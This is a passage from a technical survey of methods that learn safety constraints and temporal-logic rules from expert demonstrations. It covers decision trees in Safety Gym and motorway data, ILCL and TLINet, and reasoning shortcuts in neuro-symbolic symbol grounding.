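Here the λᵢ are the mixture weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, because the true constraint could forbid everything outside the mixtures and still fit the demonstrations.

The tree's boxes surround single steps, so the guarantee does not extend to policies. An agent that spends half its steps at (0.6, 0.5) and half at (0.9, 0.5) has an average position of (0.75, 0.5), which is inside a box even though the agent is in the forbidden area half the time. Conversely, an agent that divides its time between (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) never breaks the formula, but its average position is outside the boxes.

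In his 2025 thesis, Baert reprints the paper without the claim that the set is convex, but he still states that a policy is safe if its average features lie inside the set. The first of these two agents is a counterexample. The mistake does not affect the experiments, because training checks the formula at every step and never uses averages. Without it, the paper supports only the much weaker claim that an agent obeys the learned formula if its every step stays inside the boxes. Whether the agent also obeys the true constraint depends on how well the boxes fit.

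The guarantee from Lindner and colleagues covers average costs, so it rules out individual violations only if the budget is zero. Their method also needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well at a simulated junction. When the set of policies known to be safe was small, their program occasionally found no usable policy and fell back on a controller that stood still before the junction. Because the costs must be weighted sums of features, representing an obstacle in the middle of a room requires suitable features, such as one for each location.

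### Robots in Safety Gym

Baert and colleagues tested the tree in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards. A simple robot called Point and a two-wheeled robot called Car each had to reach a goal in the Goal task and push a box to a goal in the Push task. The tree used 20 measurements: four for speed and acceleration, and 16 sensor readings, each of which rises from 0 to 1 as a hazard gets closer in one direction. The experts were again agents trained with the true constraint.

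On all four combinations, agents trained with the learned formula came close to the experts' reward and true cost. Agents trained with the group's own neural method, maximum causal entropy inverse constrained reinforcement learning, did not learn a satisfactory policy. The Push results are hard to interpret because even the experts did badly on Push.

The researchers then applied each formula to the other robots and tasks. In the table, the first number is the reward and the second is the true cost, both averaged over ten runs.

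| Formula learned from | Point, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

Formulas transferred poorly between tasks. Formulas learned on Goal were too permissive for Push, where they roughly doubled the cost. In the other direction, the formulas reduced the cost but were so strict that the robots earned almost no reward. The hazards are dangerous in the same way on both tasks, which suggests that the formulas describe how experts move on a particular task as well as what they must avoid.

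Baert and colleagues describe transfer between robots on the same task as the most successful kind, but the results were uneven. The Point robot kept 88% of its reward on Goal when it used the formula from the Car robot, though its cost rose by 47%. Car kept only a third of its reward with the formula from Point.

One possible reason is that experts avoid more than the hazards themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failure states. For a vehicle near a tree, these include positions where it is too late to brake or turn. They depend on how the vehicle can move, so a rule learned from an agile robot may be wrong for a less agile one.

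The pruned formula for Point on the Goal task has 18 clauses. Some are plain limits, such as a maximum forward speed. Others make the limit in one direction depend on readings in other directions, with thresholds from 0.66 to 0.94. Four of the 16 directions do not appear, although a hazard there is just as dangerous. A person would probably write one rule for all directions, but the tree has no variable for "any direction".

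The researchers also had to choose how many cuts the tree could make in a row. Deeper trees gave stricter formulas, which tended to lower both cost and reward. They picked the best depth for each environment, apparently by comparing the trained agents. Picking a depth is harder when the true constraint is unknown, because nobody can measure the true cost.

### Motorway driving

For a more realistic test, Baert and colleagues used highD, a dataset of vehicle trajectories recorded on German motorways. The ten measurements were the car's speed in two directions, its distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in three lanes, and its distances to the two road edges. One experiment used 52 traffic scenes and another 3,000. The two comparison agents had no learned constraints. One received an ordinary reward, and the other was also penalized for collisions and leaving the road.

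In both experiments, the agents with the learned formula left the road less often, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than either comparison agent. This is the best evidence that the method can learn something useful from recordings of real people. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the tree, because the comparison agents learned nothing from the recordings and no other method that learns from them was tested. Avoiding the road edge is also an easy rule to learn from motorway traffic, since hardly anyone drives off the road.

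The true rules are unknown, so the researchers could not measure violations. They call one rule in the printed formula, which pushes cars to the left, debatable. They report results from the agents' training, not from held-out scenes. The experiment does not show how the formula would work on a different road.

### Reward, simulators and unseen states

The autoencoder method requires a known reward and a simulator for training the nominal policy. The tree can produce its formula without either, which is useful when only recordings are available. Training an agent and pruning the clauses later requires both.

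Without the reward, the tree cannot distinguish a place experts were not allowed to enter from one they had no reason to enter, so it forbids both. The 2023 paper suggested that the tree would overfit less than the method of Lindner and colleagues because it uses only the most informative measurements. In the conclusion of his thesis, however, Baert says the tree tends to overfit the demonstrations because it ignores the reward.

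Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, make the treatment of unseen states an explicit choice, set by a distance threshold. Like the autoencoder method, theirs takes negative examples from the states that a reward-seeking agent visits. It keeps only trajectories that earn clearly more than the demonstrations, then marks the states in them whose average distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds the threshold. A threshold of zero marks almost every state on these trajectories that is absent from the demonstrations as forbidden, while a high threshold marks only the states furthest from the demonstrations. The program repeats the process after each round of training and stores earlier negative examples, so it can find a second forbidden area after learning the first.

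The threshold is easy to understand if all the measurements are distances in metres. It is harder to set when they mix speeds, angles and distances. In that case, Peng and Billard rescale the measurements and mark a fixed percentage of the most distant states. Their method did better than the alternatives in four environments, but it stores the result in a neural network. The method's negative examples could in principle train a rule network instead.

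| Method | Reward needed to learn the constraint? | Simulator needed to learn it? | What happens to unseen states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and rule network | yes | yes | depends on where the learned boundaries extend | DNF |
| One-class tree | no | no | forbidden, unless pruning removes the clause | DNF |
| Lindner and colleagues | no | no | behaviour outside the mixtures is forbidden | limits on average features |
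| Peng and Billard | yes | yes | a distance threshold helps decide | neural network |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes, in the main version | no | forbidden if close to a demonstration and more rewarding | neural network |

In the later work in the last row, Zhang and colleagues replace the simulator with a model learned from the demonstrations. This model is reliable only near the recorded trajectories, so the method has little evidence about states far from them. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also worked without a simulator, needed a second set of recordings from policies that might break the constraint.

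### Later work

More demonstrations in the right places would help with unseen states, whichever method learns the formula. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2026) presents a method that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration using a statistical model of the unknown constraint, including the model's uncertainty at each point. In simulations and on real hardware, this method recovered constraints more accurately than using demonstrations with random starts and goals. For the car that could never change lanes, a single requested demonstration that starts in one lane and ends in the other might be enough.

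Baert proposes combining the tree with reward-based inference, but the thesis does not test the idea. A decision tree would replace the neural cost function, and the agent's trajectories would supply negative examples in each round. A later tree might lose a constraint that an earlier one had found, so the program would keep every tree. This would bring the reward back into the method while keeping the rules readable, although a formula made from dozens of trees could be long.

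*EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that learns readable driving rules from nuPlan, another dataset of recorded traffic. The rules include stopping at red lights, minimum distances to other vehicles, minimum times to collision and lane-dependent speed limits. The system fits the thresholds to the data, then uses the rules to check the actions of driving policies trained without them. This is a stronger test of transfer than the highD experiment because both the policies and the simulated roads are new.

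The rule about red lights uses temporal logic, which neither the tree nor the rule network can express. According to *ILCL*, earlier methods for learning logical constraints, including one-class trees, mostly produce simple conditions that hold at every time step or at particular ones.

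## Learning constraints about order and timing

The rule "avoid the blue area until you reach the green one" is a condition on a robot's whole trajectory. A photograph of the robot in the blue area isn't enough to tell whether it broke the rule, because that depends on whether it had reached the green area earlier.

The rule networks and one-class trees in the previous sections evaluate one step at a time, so they can only either always forbid the blue area or always allow it. If the experts visit green and then cross blue, their recordings contain permitted steps in the blue area, and a one-step method will probably treat the area as harmless. Adding the measurement "has reached green" would solve the problem, but somebody would have to know in advance that reaching green matters. Programs that learn temporal formulas can search the recordings for such events.

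### Robustness

The robustness of a trajectory is positive if the trajectory satisfies a temporal formula and negative if it violates the formula. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, define it by rules like these, where F and G stand for any formulas:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| F and G | the smaller of the two values |
| F or G | the larger of the two values |
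| always F | the smallest value of F at any step |
| eventually F | the largest value of F at any step |
| F until G | the largest value, over all steps t, of min(G at t, smallest value of F from step 0 to t) |

Suppose "avoid blue" means staying more than 2 metres from the blue area's centre, and "reach green" means coming within 1 metre of the green area's centre. The robot moves as follows:

| Step | Distance to blue (m) | Distance to green (m) | "Blue > 2" | "Green < 1" | Smallest "blue > 2" so far | "Until" value at this step |
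|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.6, so the robot satisfies "avoid blue until you reach green". "Always avoid blue" has a robustness of −1 because of step 4, and "eventually reach green" has a robustness of 0.6. Joining these two formulas with "and" gives −1, and with "or" gives 0.6. Swapping the last two steps would not change the values of "always" and "eventually", but it would lower the value of "until" to −1.

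The numbers here are easy to interpret because they are all in metres. In a formula about speed and distance, "and" would compare 2 km/h with 1 metre, so the result would depend on the choice of units.

Published definitions of "until" also differ. Under the rule in the table, the first condition must still hold at the step when the second becomes true, while the definition in the first section required it only before that step. Innes and Ramamoorthy use a third definition in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*. One of their rules is that a robot must not tip a cup until it is close to the bowl. Under their definition, a robot that never reaches the bowl still satisfies this rule if it never tips the cup. Anyone approving a learned formula needs to know which definition the program uses.

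### Smooth versions of minimum and maximum

Robustness guides gradient descent better than a true-or-false value does. In the example, relaxing the green threshold from 1 to 1.1 metres raises the robustness from 0.6 to 0.7. But as in the rule network's "or" layer, only one value gets a gradient, so changing the blue threshold slightly has no effect.

Researchers therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Two common choices for values x₁, …, xₙ are:

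softmax average = Σᵢ xᵢ exp(τxᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(τxᵢ)

log-sum-exp = (1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(τxᵢ)

Both approach the true maximum as τ grows. The minimum follows from the maximum by reversing the signs before and after.

At lower values of τ, the approximation can change whether a formula counts as true. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a condition has robustness 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2 at four steps. "Eventually" is true, with a robustness of 0.1, but at τ = 1 the softmax average is −0.246. The opposite mistake, counting a violation as compliance, is worse for safety rules. If the values are −0.1, 0.1, 1 and 2, "always" is false, but the corresponding smooth minimum is +0.246. Log-sum-exp errs in the other direction, giving −0.92 for this "always" formula, which is too strict, and +0.92 for the "eventually" formula, which is too generous.

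Li and colleagues correct the sign by dividing all the values by the absolute value of the largest one before calculating the weights. The first four values become 1, −1, −10 and −20, the last two get almost no weight, and the result is 0.076. They prove that the sign is always right if two settings are high enough for the number of values. With both settings at 1, as in the example, their condition covers up to eight values, so longer recordings need higher settings.

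Errors can also come from the software. *GradSTL* provides a formally verified implementation of differentiable robustness that works even when measurements are unevenly spaced in time.

### Learning time windows

A time window causes the same difficulty as a true-or-false test because each step is either inside or outside it. Kapoor and colleagues blur the window's edges with sigmoid functions, so that a step near an edge counts partially, and sharpen the edges during training. Li and colleagues had already included trainable windows in TLINet, though Kapoor and colleagues believed their method was the first to learn time windows by differentiation.

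To test the idea, Kapoor and colleagues generated 20-step signals that were 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, with noise added. The program had to find the longest window in which "always (signal > 0)" was true. After 5,000 gradient steps, which would take about 0.6 seconds at the speed they report, it found the right window apart from the noise.

All the signals in this test satisfied the formula. The program could learn without negative examples because it looked for the strictest rule that the signals allowed, and a longer window makes an "always" rule stricter. Preferring strict rules would not have helped it choose between "always" and "until", but it did not have to, because people had already supplied the rest of the formula.

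Speed matters when a program has to evaluate thousands of candidate formulas. The earlier STLCG library worked through a signal one step at a time, while STLCG++ processes all the steps together. On graphics processors, this reduced computing time by roughly 95% in one version and 85% in the other. However, STLCG++'s memory use grows with the square of the signal's length, and with its cube for the "until" operator.

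### Networks that choose the operators

*Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan and Julius, 2021) turns a formula into a network with one node for each operator. People choose the structure of the formula, and training sets the thresholds and a weight for each condition and time step. In one example, a formula about a delivery robot requires a condition to hold "always" from step 0 to step 4, but steps 3 and 4 have more than 99% of the weight. Yan and Julius suggest setting the small weights to zero to save memory. This changes the rule, since the condition then has to hold at two steps instead of five. A reader who sees "always" without the weights would misunderstand the rule.

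TLINet also learns the structure. It uses the fact that the minimum of some values is the negative of the maximum of their negatives. If κ is a switch that equals 1 or −1, one expression covers both:

κ × max(κx₁, …, κxₙ)

This is the maximum when κ = 1, which represents "eventually" or "or", and the minimum when κ = −1, which represents "always" or "and". Training learns a probability for each position of the switch and for including each part of the formula, and an added penalty pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. A five-layer network can then shrink to a short formula, such as "always, from step 0 to 10, (eventually, 3 to 7 steps later, x < −0.7)".

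TLINet has no "until" operator. It could express "until" as an "or" with one clause for each step at which the switch might happen, but a 25-step trajectory would need 25 clauses. TLINet also needs recordings that people have labelled as desired or undesired, as Yan and Julius's network does. More recent work in this line still uses labels. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) starts from a labelled data set, and *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) applies TLINet to performance targets for communication systems.

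### An agent that supplies the failures

*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for labelled failures by training two networks in turn. The first learns a temporal formula that separates the demonstrations from an agent's trajectories. The second is the agent's policy, which learns to satisfy the formula as robustly as possible. The policy's new trajectories then become negative examples for the next round. The agent's random initial behaviour supplies the first negative examples, so the method needs no data besides the demonstrations, but it does require a model of how the agent's actions change its position.

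In the first test, a simulated robot had to visit area A or B, then visit C, and always avoid an obstacle. There were 300 demonstrations of 20 steps and no labelled failures. After four rounds, the formula was:

(eventually, steps 2–14, distance to A < 1.5, or eventually, steps 4–12, distance to B < 0.86) and eventually, steps 12–20, distance to C < 0.69

Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that this formula reveals the task of visiting A or B and then C. It mostly does, but the time windows for A and C overlap, so a robot that reached C at step 12 and A at step 14 would also satisfy the formula.

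The formula also leaves out the obstacle, although every demonstration avoided it and the distance to it was one of the four measurements. The researchers explain that the formula could already separate the two sets of trajectories without it, and training favoured short formulas. This is a serious failure for a safety constraint. A formula only has to exclude what the agent has done, so once the agent follows much the same route as the experts, the formula doesn't need to include the obstacle. If somebody then moved area B behind the obstacle, the formula would allow the robot to drive straight through it.

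The second test did use labelled failures. A car approached a pedestrian crossing in fog and could not detect whether anyone was on it, but it could detect the car in the next lane. Half of the 800 simulated recordings were failures, in which the car stopped at an empty crossing or did not slow down for a pedestrian. The learned formula correctly required the car to keep moving if the other car kept moving, and to stop if the other car slowed down. The agent's own trajectories after the first round revealed an error that the labelled failures had missed. The car drove too fast and stopped a long way from the other one, and the final formula included a speed limit that ruled this out.

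The researchers then added a speed limit of their own and later lowered it from 10 to 4, and the retrained car stayed within the new limit. This shows that a formula people can edit is useful in practice. But the learned time windows, such as "steps 42 to 55", are measured from the start of the recording, so they would be wrong if the crossing were further down the road.

| Method | What people supply | What training finds | Examples needed |
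|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Julius | structure of the formula | thresholds and weights | labelled successes and failures |
| Kapoor and colleagues, window test | everything except the window | time window | successes only |
| Li and colleagues | number and type of layers | thresholds, windows and operators | labelled successes and failures |
| Liu, Li and colleagues, robot test | layers and a model of the robot's motion | thresholds, windows and operators | demonstrations only |
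| Liu, Li and colleagues, driving test | layers and a model of the car's motion | thresholds, windows and operators | demonstrations and labelled failures |

### ILCL's search for formulas

Cho, Jang and Park developed *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning) to learn constraints on order. Unlike the method of Liu, Li and colleagues, it uses a known reward, so the agent can increase its reward by taking forbidden shortcuts. It adapts the two-player game of Kim and colleagues. One player looks for a formula that the experts satisfy and earlier agents violate, and the other trains a new agent to maximize reward while obeying that formula.

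The formula search uses a genetic algorithm rather than gradients. It keeps a population of formulas, selects the best and combines or alters them to produce new ones. Each formula is a tree, and each leaf compares one measurement with a threshold. The operators include "and", "or", "next", "always", "eventually", "until" and "release". "F releases G" means that G must hold up to and including the step at which F becomes true, or throughout if F never does. The formulas have no time limits, so they do not depend on when something happened in a recording.

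A round of the search works like this:

1. The program builds simple formulas from the measurements. With 10 measurements there are 860 of them, 60 with one condition and 800 that combine two conditions with "until" or "release". It uses only some of these, to save time, and adds larger random formulas and the results of earlier rounds.
2. For each formula, a random search method called dual annealing looks for the thresholds that give the highest score.
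3. The program keeps the formulas with the best scores. It exchanges branches between them, replaces or removes parts and inserts operators.
4. It repeats the scoring and recombination up to four or five times, depending on the task, and stops early if a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every agent trajectory.

The score, or fitness, of a formula F is:

fitness(F) = (share of agent trajectories that violate F) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies F, otherwise 0)

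The program also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the tree. Suppose there are 200 agent trajectories and F rejects 150 of them. If all 20 demonstrations satisfy F, its fitness is 0.75 before the penalty. If only 19 do, its fitness is zero.

A single violation can therefore eliminate the true rule, much as one bad recording prevented the ILASP-based method from learning a red-light rule. The risk grows with the number of demonstrations. If each one had a 2% chance of breaking the rule, a set of 100 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one violation. Cho and colleagues used only demonstrations without violations, so their experiments do not show how well the search would work on ordinary human recordings.

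### Training an agent to obey a temporal formula

To obey "avoid blue until you reach green", the agent has to keep track of whether it has reached green. ILCL converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events happen. The automaton for this rule starts in "waiting", moves to "done" if the agent reaches green first, and moves to "failed" if the agent comes too close to blue first. The automaton's state is added to the agent's measurements, so the agent can learn to avoid blue in "waiting" and enter it freely in "done".

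A trajectory that ends in "waiting" also violates the rule, but nobody can know this until it ends. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) handles unfinished trajectories by adding a third truth value, "unknown". An "always" rule with a time window becomes false at the first violation and otherwise remains unknown until the window closes.

In ILCL, the agent learns the cost of a trajectory only when it ends. If ρ is the robustness, the cost is:

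cost = α × (1 if the formula is violated, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × min(max(−ρ, 0), Υ) / Υ

The first part penalises every violation equally, and the second penalises large violations more, up to a limit Υ. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 2, a trajectory with a robustness of −1 receives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

Reinforcement learning needs a cost for each step, so the program gives each step the average cost of all the stored trajectories that contain it. Suppose 40 of 100 stored trajectories enter blue too early, each with a cost of 0.75, and the other 60 obey the rule and have a cost of 0. Leaving the starting point occurs in all 100, so it gets 0.30. Entering blue while "waiting" occurs only in the 40 bad trajectories, so it gets 0.75. Entering blue after "done" occurs only in good ones, so it gets 0. Harmless early steps can therefore get some cost, but less than the step that breaks the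 rule.

The agent's policy is a neural network trained with gradients. During training, the program penalizes violations of the formula more heavily if the agent violates it too often. Afterwards, the program passes only trajectories that satisfy the current formula to the next round of the search, which therefore looks for what the formula still fails to exclude. At the end, the program chooses the formula whose agent acts most like the experts in the states the experts visited. It does not automatically keep the last formula, because the game may not have converged after a limited number of rounds.

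### How well ILCL worked

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New conditions for the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | different areas and a larger space |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | different areas and a larger space |
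| Wiping | press hard enough between two points, and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | wavy surfaces |
| Peg insertion | keep the peg in contact with the hole once it has tilted far enough, and with the gripper until it is fully inserted | 100 | holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, instead of 10 at most |

ILCL was compared with five other methods. Three learn constraints on single steps: the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, the game-based method of Kim and colleagues, and transferable constraint learning. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, imitate experts by dividing a task into stages. All the methods received measurements related to the true rules, so none had to discover which measurements mattered.

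On the training tasks, ILCL had the lowest violation rates and earned about as much reward as the experts. Its violation rate reached 32.5% on the first navigation task, still far below that of the best alternative. In the new conditions, every other method broke the rules in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where its agent often stayed at the starting point.

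This is strong evidence that learning rules about order requires a method that can represent order. It is much weaker evidence for the genetic search, because none of the five alternatives learns temporal formulas. A comparison with the method of Liu, Li and colleagues would have been more informative.

ILCL also broke the true rule in 63.3% of trajectories when it inserted pegs at the new angles. Cho and colleagues note that the violations were small on average, and that a trajectory counts as a violation even if it breaks the rule at only one step. They also blame the policy training, which treats the formula as a cost and may therefore produce a policy that violates it at times to earn more reward.

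One test separated errors in the formula from the agent's failure to follow it. It used one learned formula for each task and 1,000 trajectories that fully satisfied that formula. The true rules were broken in 1.3% of these trajectories on the first navigation task, 18.5% on the second, none on wiping and 11.2% on peg insertion, for an average of 7.8%. The peg agents' violation rate was 63.3%, which suggests that they mostly failed to follow the formula they had, although the 11.2% comes from one example formula and the 63.3% covers five. The 18.5% reflects errors in the formula itself, because an agent that obeyed it perfectly would still visit the areas in the wrong way in almost one run in five.

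The researchers also tried the peg rule on a real robot arm, with holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. After training for four hours on the real equipment for each angle, the arm inserted the peg at all three angles and kept it in steady contact. These trials show that a rule learned in simulation can work on a real robot, but not how reliably, because the researchers report no success rate.

### Finding the events as well as their order

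ILCL starts from measurements such as "distance to green". Baert describes a method for grid worlds that does not need a list of the places that matter. It builds a description of the task from statements of the form "always p", "eventually p" and "p, then q", where p can be any cell that the experts or the agent visited.

In each round, the program picks the statement that best separates the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories, adds it to the description with "and", and retrains the agent. In one example, the experts fetched a resource at cell (31, 36) and then went to cell (31, 23). The agent at first moved randomly, and the program learned "eventually (31, 23)". After retraining, the agent went to that cell but skipped (31, 36), so the program added "eventually (31, 36)". In the third round, it added a statement that the agent must visit (31, 36) and then (31, 23). It then removed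 the first two statements because the third implies them. The program also finds forbidden cells by comparing the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations.

The program measures separation by information gain, which is how much a statement reduces uncertainty about whether a trajectory came from an expert. With 50 demonstrations and 50 agent trajectories, a statement that is true of every demonstration and no agent trajectory has a gain of 1. If one demonstration violates it, the gain falls only to 0.93, whereas the fitness in ILCL would fall to zero. The program stops adding statements when the gain drops below 0.2, so it should tolerate some bad recordings, but Baert did not test this. A statement and its negation always have the same gain, so the program must separately check which of the two the experts satisfy.

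Baert tested eight tasks with 50 demonstrations for each environment. When people supplied the important places, both the full method and a simpler version that always compared the experts with a random agent solved every task. When the programs had to find the places themselves, only the full method solved all eight. Comparing the experts with an improving agent was therefore most useful when there were many possible explanations.

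With fewer demonstrations, the formulas grew longer while the agents remained just as successful, so success on the task is a poor check on the formula. A formula can also be too short. Baert gives the example of a corridor with places a, b and c in a row, where "visit a and c" produces the same behaviour as "visit a, b and c", although the two would differ on another map. The learned places are fixed cells, so they would have to be found again on a new map. The method also does not work in continuous spaces.

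### Earlier methods and unreliable recordings

Researchers had learned temporal formulas from successful demonstrations well before ILCL. Shah and colleagues (2018), according to Baert, used Bayesian inference to learn a probability distribution over formulas. Their method requires the truth value of each predicate at every step. Another early method searched for formulas that the demonstrations satisfied as tightly as possible, like drawing the smallest box around the data.

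*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) argues that tightness may be a poor guide when experts are pursuing a goal. Its method learns both the structure and the thresholds of a formula in continuous spaces, from successful demonstrations that need not be optimal. It extends earlier work on fixed constraints to constraints that depend on what has already happened. Baert notes that this approach requires complete knowledge of how actions change the environment, while ILCL and Baert's method learn by trying actions.

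Other researchers supplied the formula themselves and used it to improve on the demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) ranks imperfect demonstrations by how well they satisfy given formulas. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a robot to stay close to a demonstration while satisfying an added rule. They argue that some rules are simple to state but would take an enormous number of examples to convey. Language models may also help people who can state a rule but cannot write temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes growing interest in translating ordinary language into formulas.

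A recording can also be wrong because a sensor failed, even if the expert obeyed the rule. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, generate several possible versions of each recording and search for the smallest formula that accepts at least one version of each. For example, if a recording contains one true-or-false reading at each of five steps, and at most one reading may be wrong, there are six versions: the original and five with one reading changed. In their tests, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. It would also make ILCL's all-or-nothing treatment of demonstrations less strict for sensor errors, but it would not help if the expert broke the rule.

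Even perfect recordings may fit several formulas. If no expert had a reason to enter the blue area, "always avoid blue" and "avoid blue until you reach green" fit the demonstrations equally well. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) asks a person to label further trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable. Each answer eliminates every formula that contradicts it, and the method can start from millions of candidates. In this example, asking whether the robot may go to green and then cross blue would be enough. The person must know which trajectories are acceptable, but does not have to write any logic or demonstrate a violation.

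## Learning the predicates from images, text and sensor data

A robot with the rule "never hold scissors close to a person" needs a detector that recognises scissors and people in a camera image. Most of the methods described so far were given this information as measurements or hand-written predicates. If the detector mistakes somebody's arm for a table leg, the rule no longer protects that person, even though it is still correct. The link between a symbol, such as close(scissors, person), and the images in which it is true is called grounding.

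The direct way to learn predicates from raw data is to label many images for every predicate, which is expensive. Researchers therefore often label only the final answer, such as "stop" or "go", and supply a formula that connects the predicates to the answer. The model then has to infer the predicates from the answers and the formula, and it can get them wrong even when all its final answers are correct.

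### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a system that gives correct answers and obeys its formula but grounds the predicates incorrectly. In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Since the answer is the same in both cases, a network can report a red light instead of a pedestrian and still be right every time. The error matters under a rule that treats the two differently, such as one that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The car would then drive on when a pedestrian is present, because the network reports only a red light.

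Many wrong groundings can fit the same training data. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that reads handwritten digits but is trained with only their sums as labels. In their two examples, a 4 and a 5 have the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the sum 5. Reading every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6 also gives 9. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit both sums, and only one is correct. Thousands more pictures of the same two pairs would not rule out any of these readings. Adding an example with a 2 and a 4 and the sum 6 leaves six readings, and then adding one with two 4s and the sum 8 leaves only the correct one.

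*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If swapping two symbols leaves every constraint true, the constraints cannot distinguish them. Gradient descent does not help either, because a shortcut fits the training labels as well as the correct grounding does.

*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) reports how often networks learned the wrong names for classes on small picture Sudokus. Each board had 16 photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats, and each class had to appear once in every row, column and block. Any of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the four classes satisfies these rules. Some boards included the true class of the top-left photograph as a hint. All eight training runs learned the classes when every board had a hint, but only two did with hints on 20% of the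 boards, and one with hints on 2%. The failed runs satisfied every constraint on every training board, but one named only 0.4% of the photographs correctly. Random guessing would get about 25%, so that network had probably learned to tell the classes apart but attached the wrong names to them.

A few well-chosen labels can therefore help a lot. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between otherwise equally good groundings. Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share predicates, much as demonstrations with different goals make constraint inference less ambiguous. Marconato and colleagues review many such remedies and conclude that avoiding shortcuts without costly labels is still an open problem.

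When the rules are learned along with the predicates, errors in one can cancel errors in the other. Suppose a network outputs "near" when an object is far away, and the rule learner learns "unsafe if not near". Every decision is correct, but anyone who reads the rule will misunderstand it. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that earlier research on shortcuts assumed fixed rules and did not cover this case.

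### Learning symbols and rules together from puzzles

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the predicates and the constraints together in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, presented at NeurIPS 2023. Their main test used Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits. The program received images of the given digits and the solution for the empty cells, but neither the rules nor labels for the handwriting. The problem is circular because the network needs the rules to correct its reading of the digits, and the rule learner needs the digits to find the rules.

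The rules are cardinality constraints, which limit how many of a chosen group of true-or-false variables may be true, such as "exactly one cell in this row contains a 7." Sudoku needs 324 of them, compared with at least 8,829 clauses in a common logical format. Each constraint has a weight for every variable, and as in the rule network, these weights must end up at 0 or 1.

Training repeats four steps:

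1. The network reads the digits in a batch of puzzles.
2. The program adjusts the weights so that each constraint's count stays as close as possible to a fixed number across the puzzles.
3. It shifts the network's readings towards values that satisfy the constraints.
4. The network trains on the corrected readings.

To push each weight u to 0 or 1, the program adds this penalty to the error:

t(u − u²)

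The penalty u − u² is zero when the weight u is 0 or 1 and largest when u is 0.5. The method is called difference-of-convex programming because u and u² are both convex functions. If the data alone would put the weight at 0.6, with an error of (u − 0.6)², then the error plus t times the penalty is smallest at u = 0.6 when t = 0, at 0.7 when t = 0.5 and at 1 when t = 0.8. A weight that the data alone would put at 0.4 moves to 0.3 when t = 0.5 and to 0 when t = 0.8.

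The program raises t gradually because a large penalty at the start can trap a weight on the wrong side. At t = 2, the first weight would fall to 0 if it started below 0.4, even though 1 fits the data better. The program also replaces the curved penalty with a straight line through its current value to keep each step simple.

A second term keeps each constraint near its own random starting point, because otherwise many constraints become copies of one another. When either term was removed, the system still read the digits correctly on at least 79.9% of the boards in the first data set, but it solved none of them.

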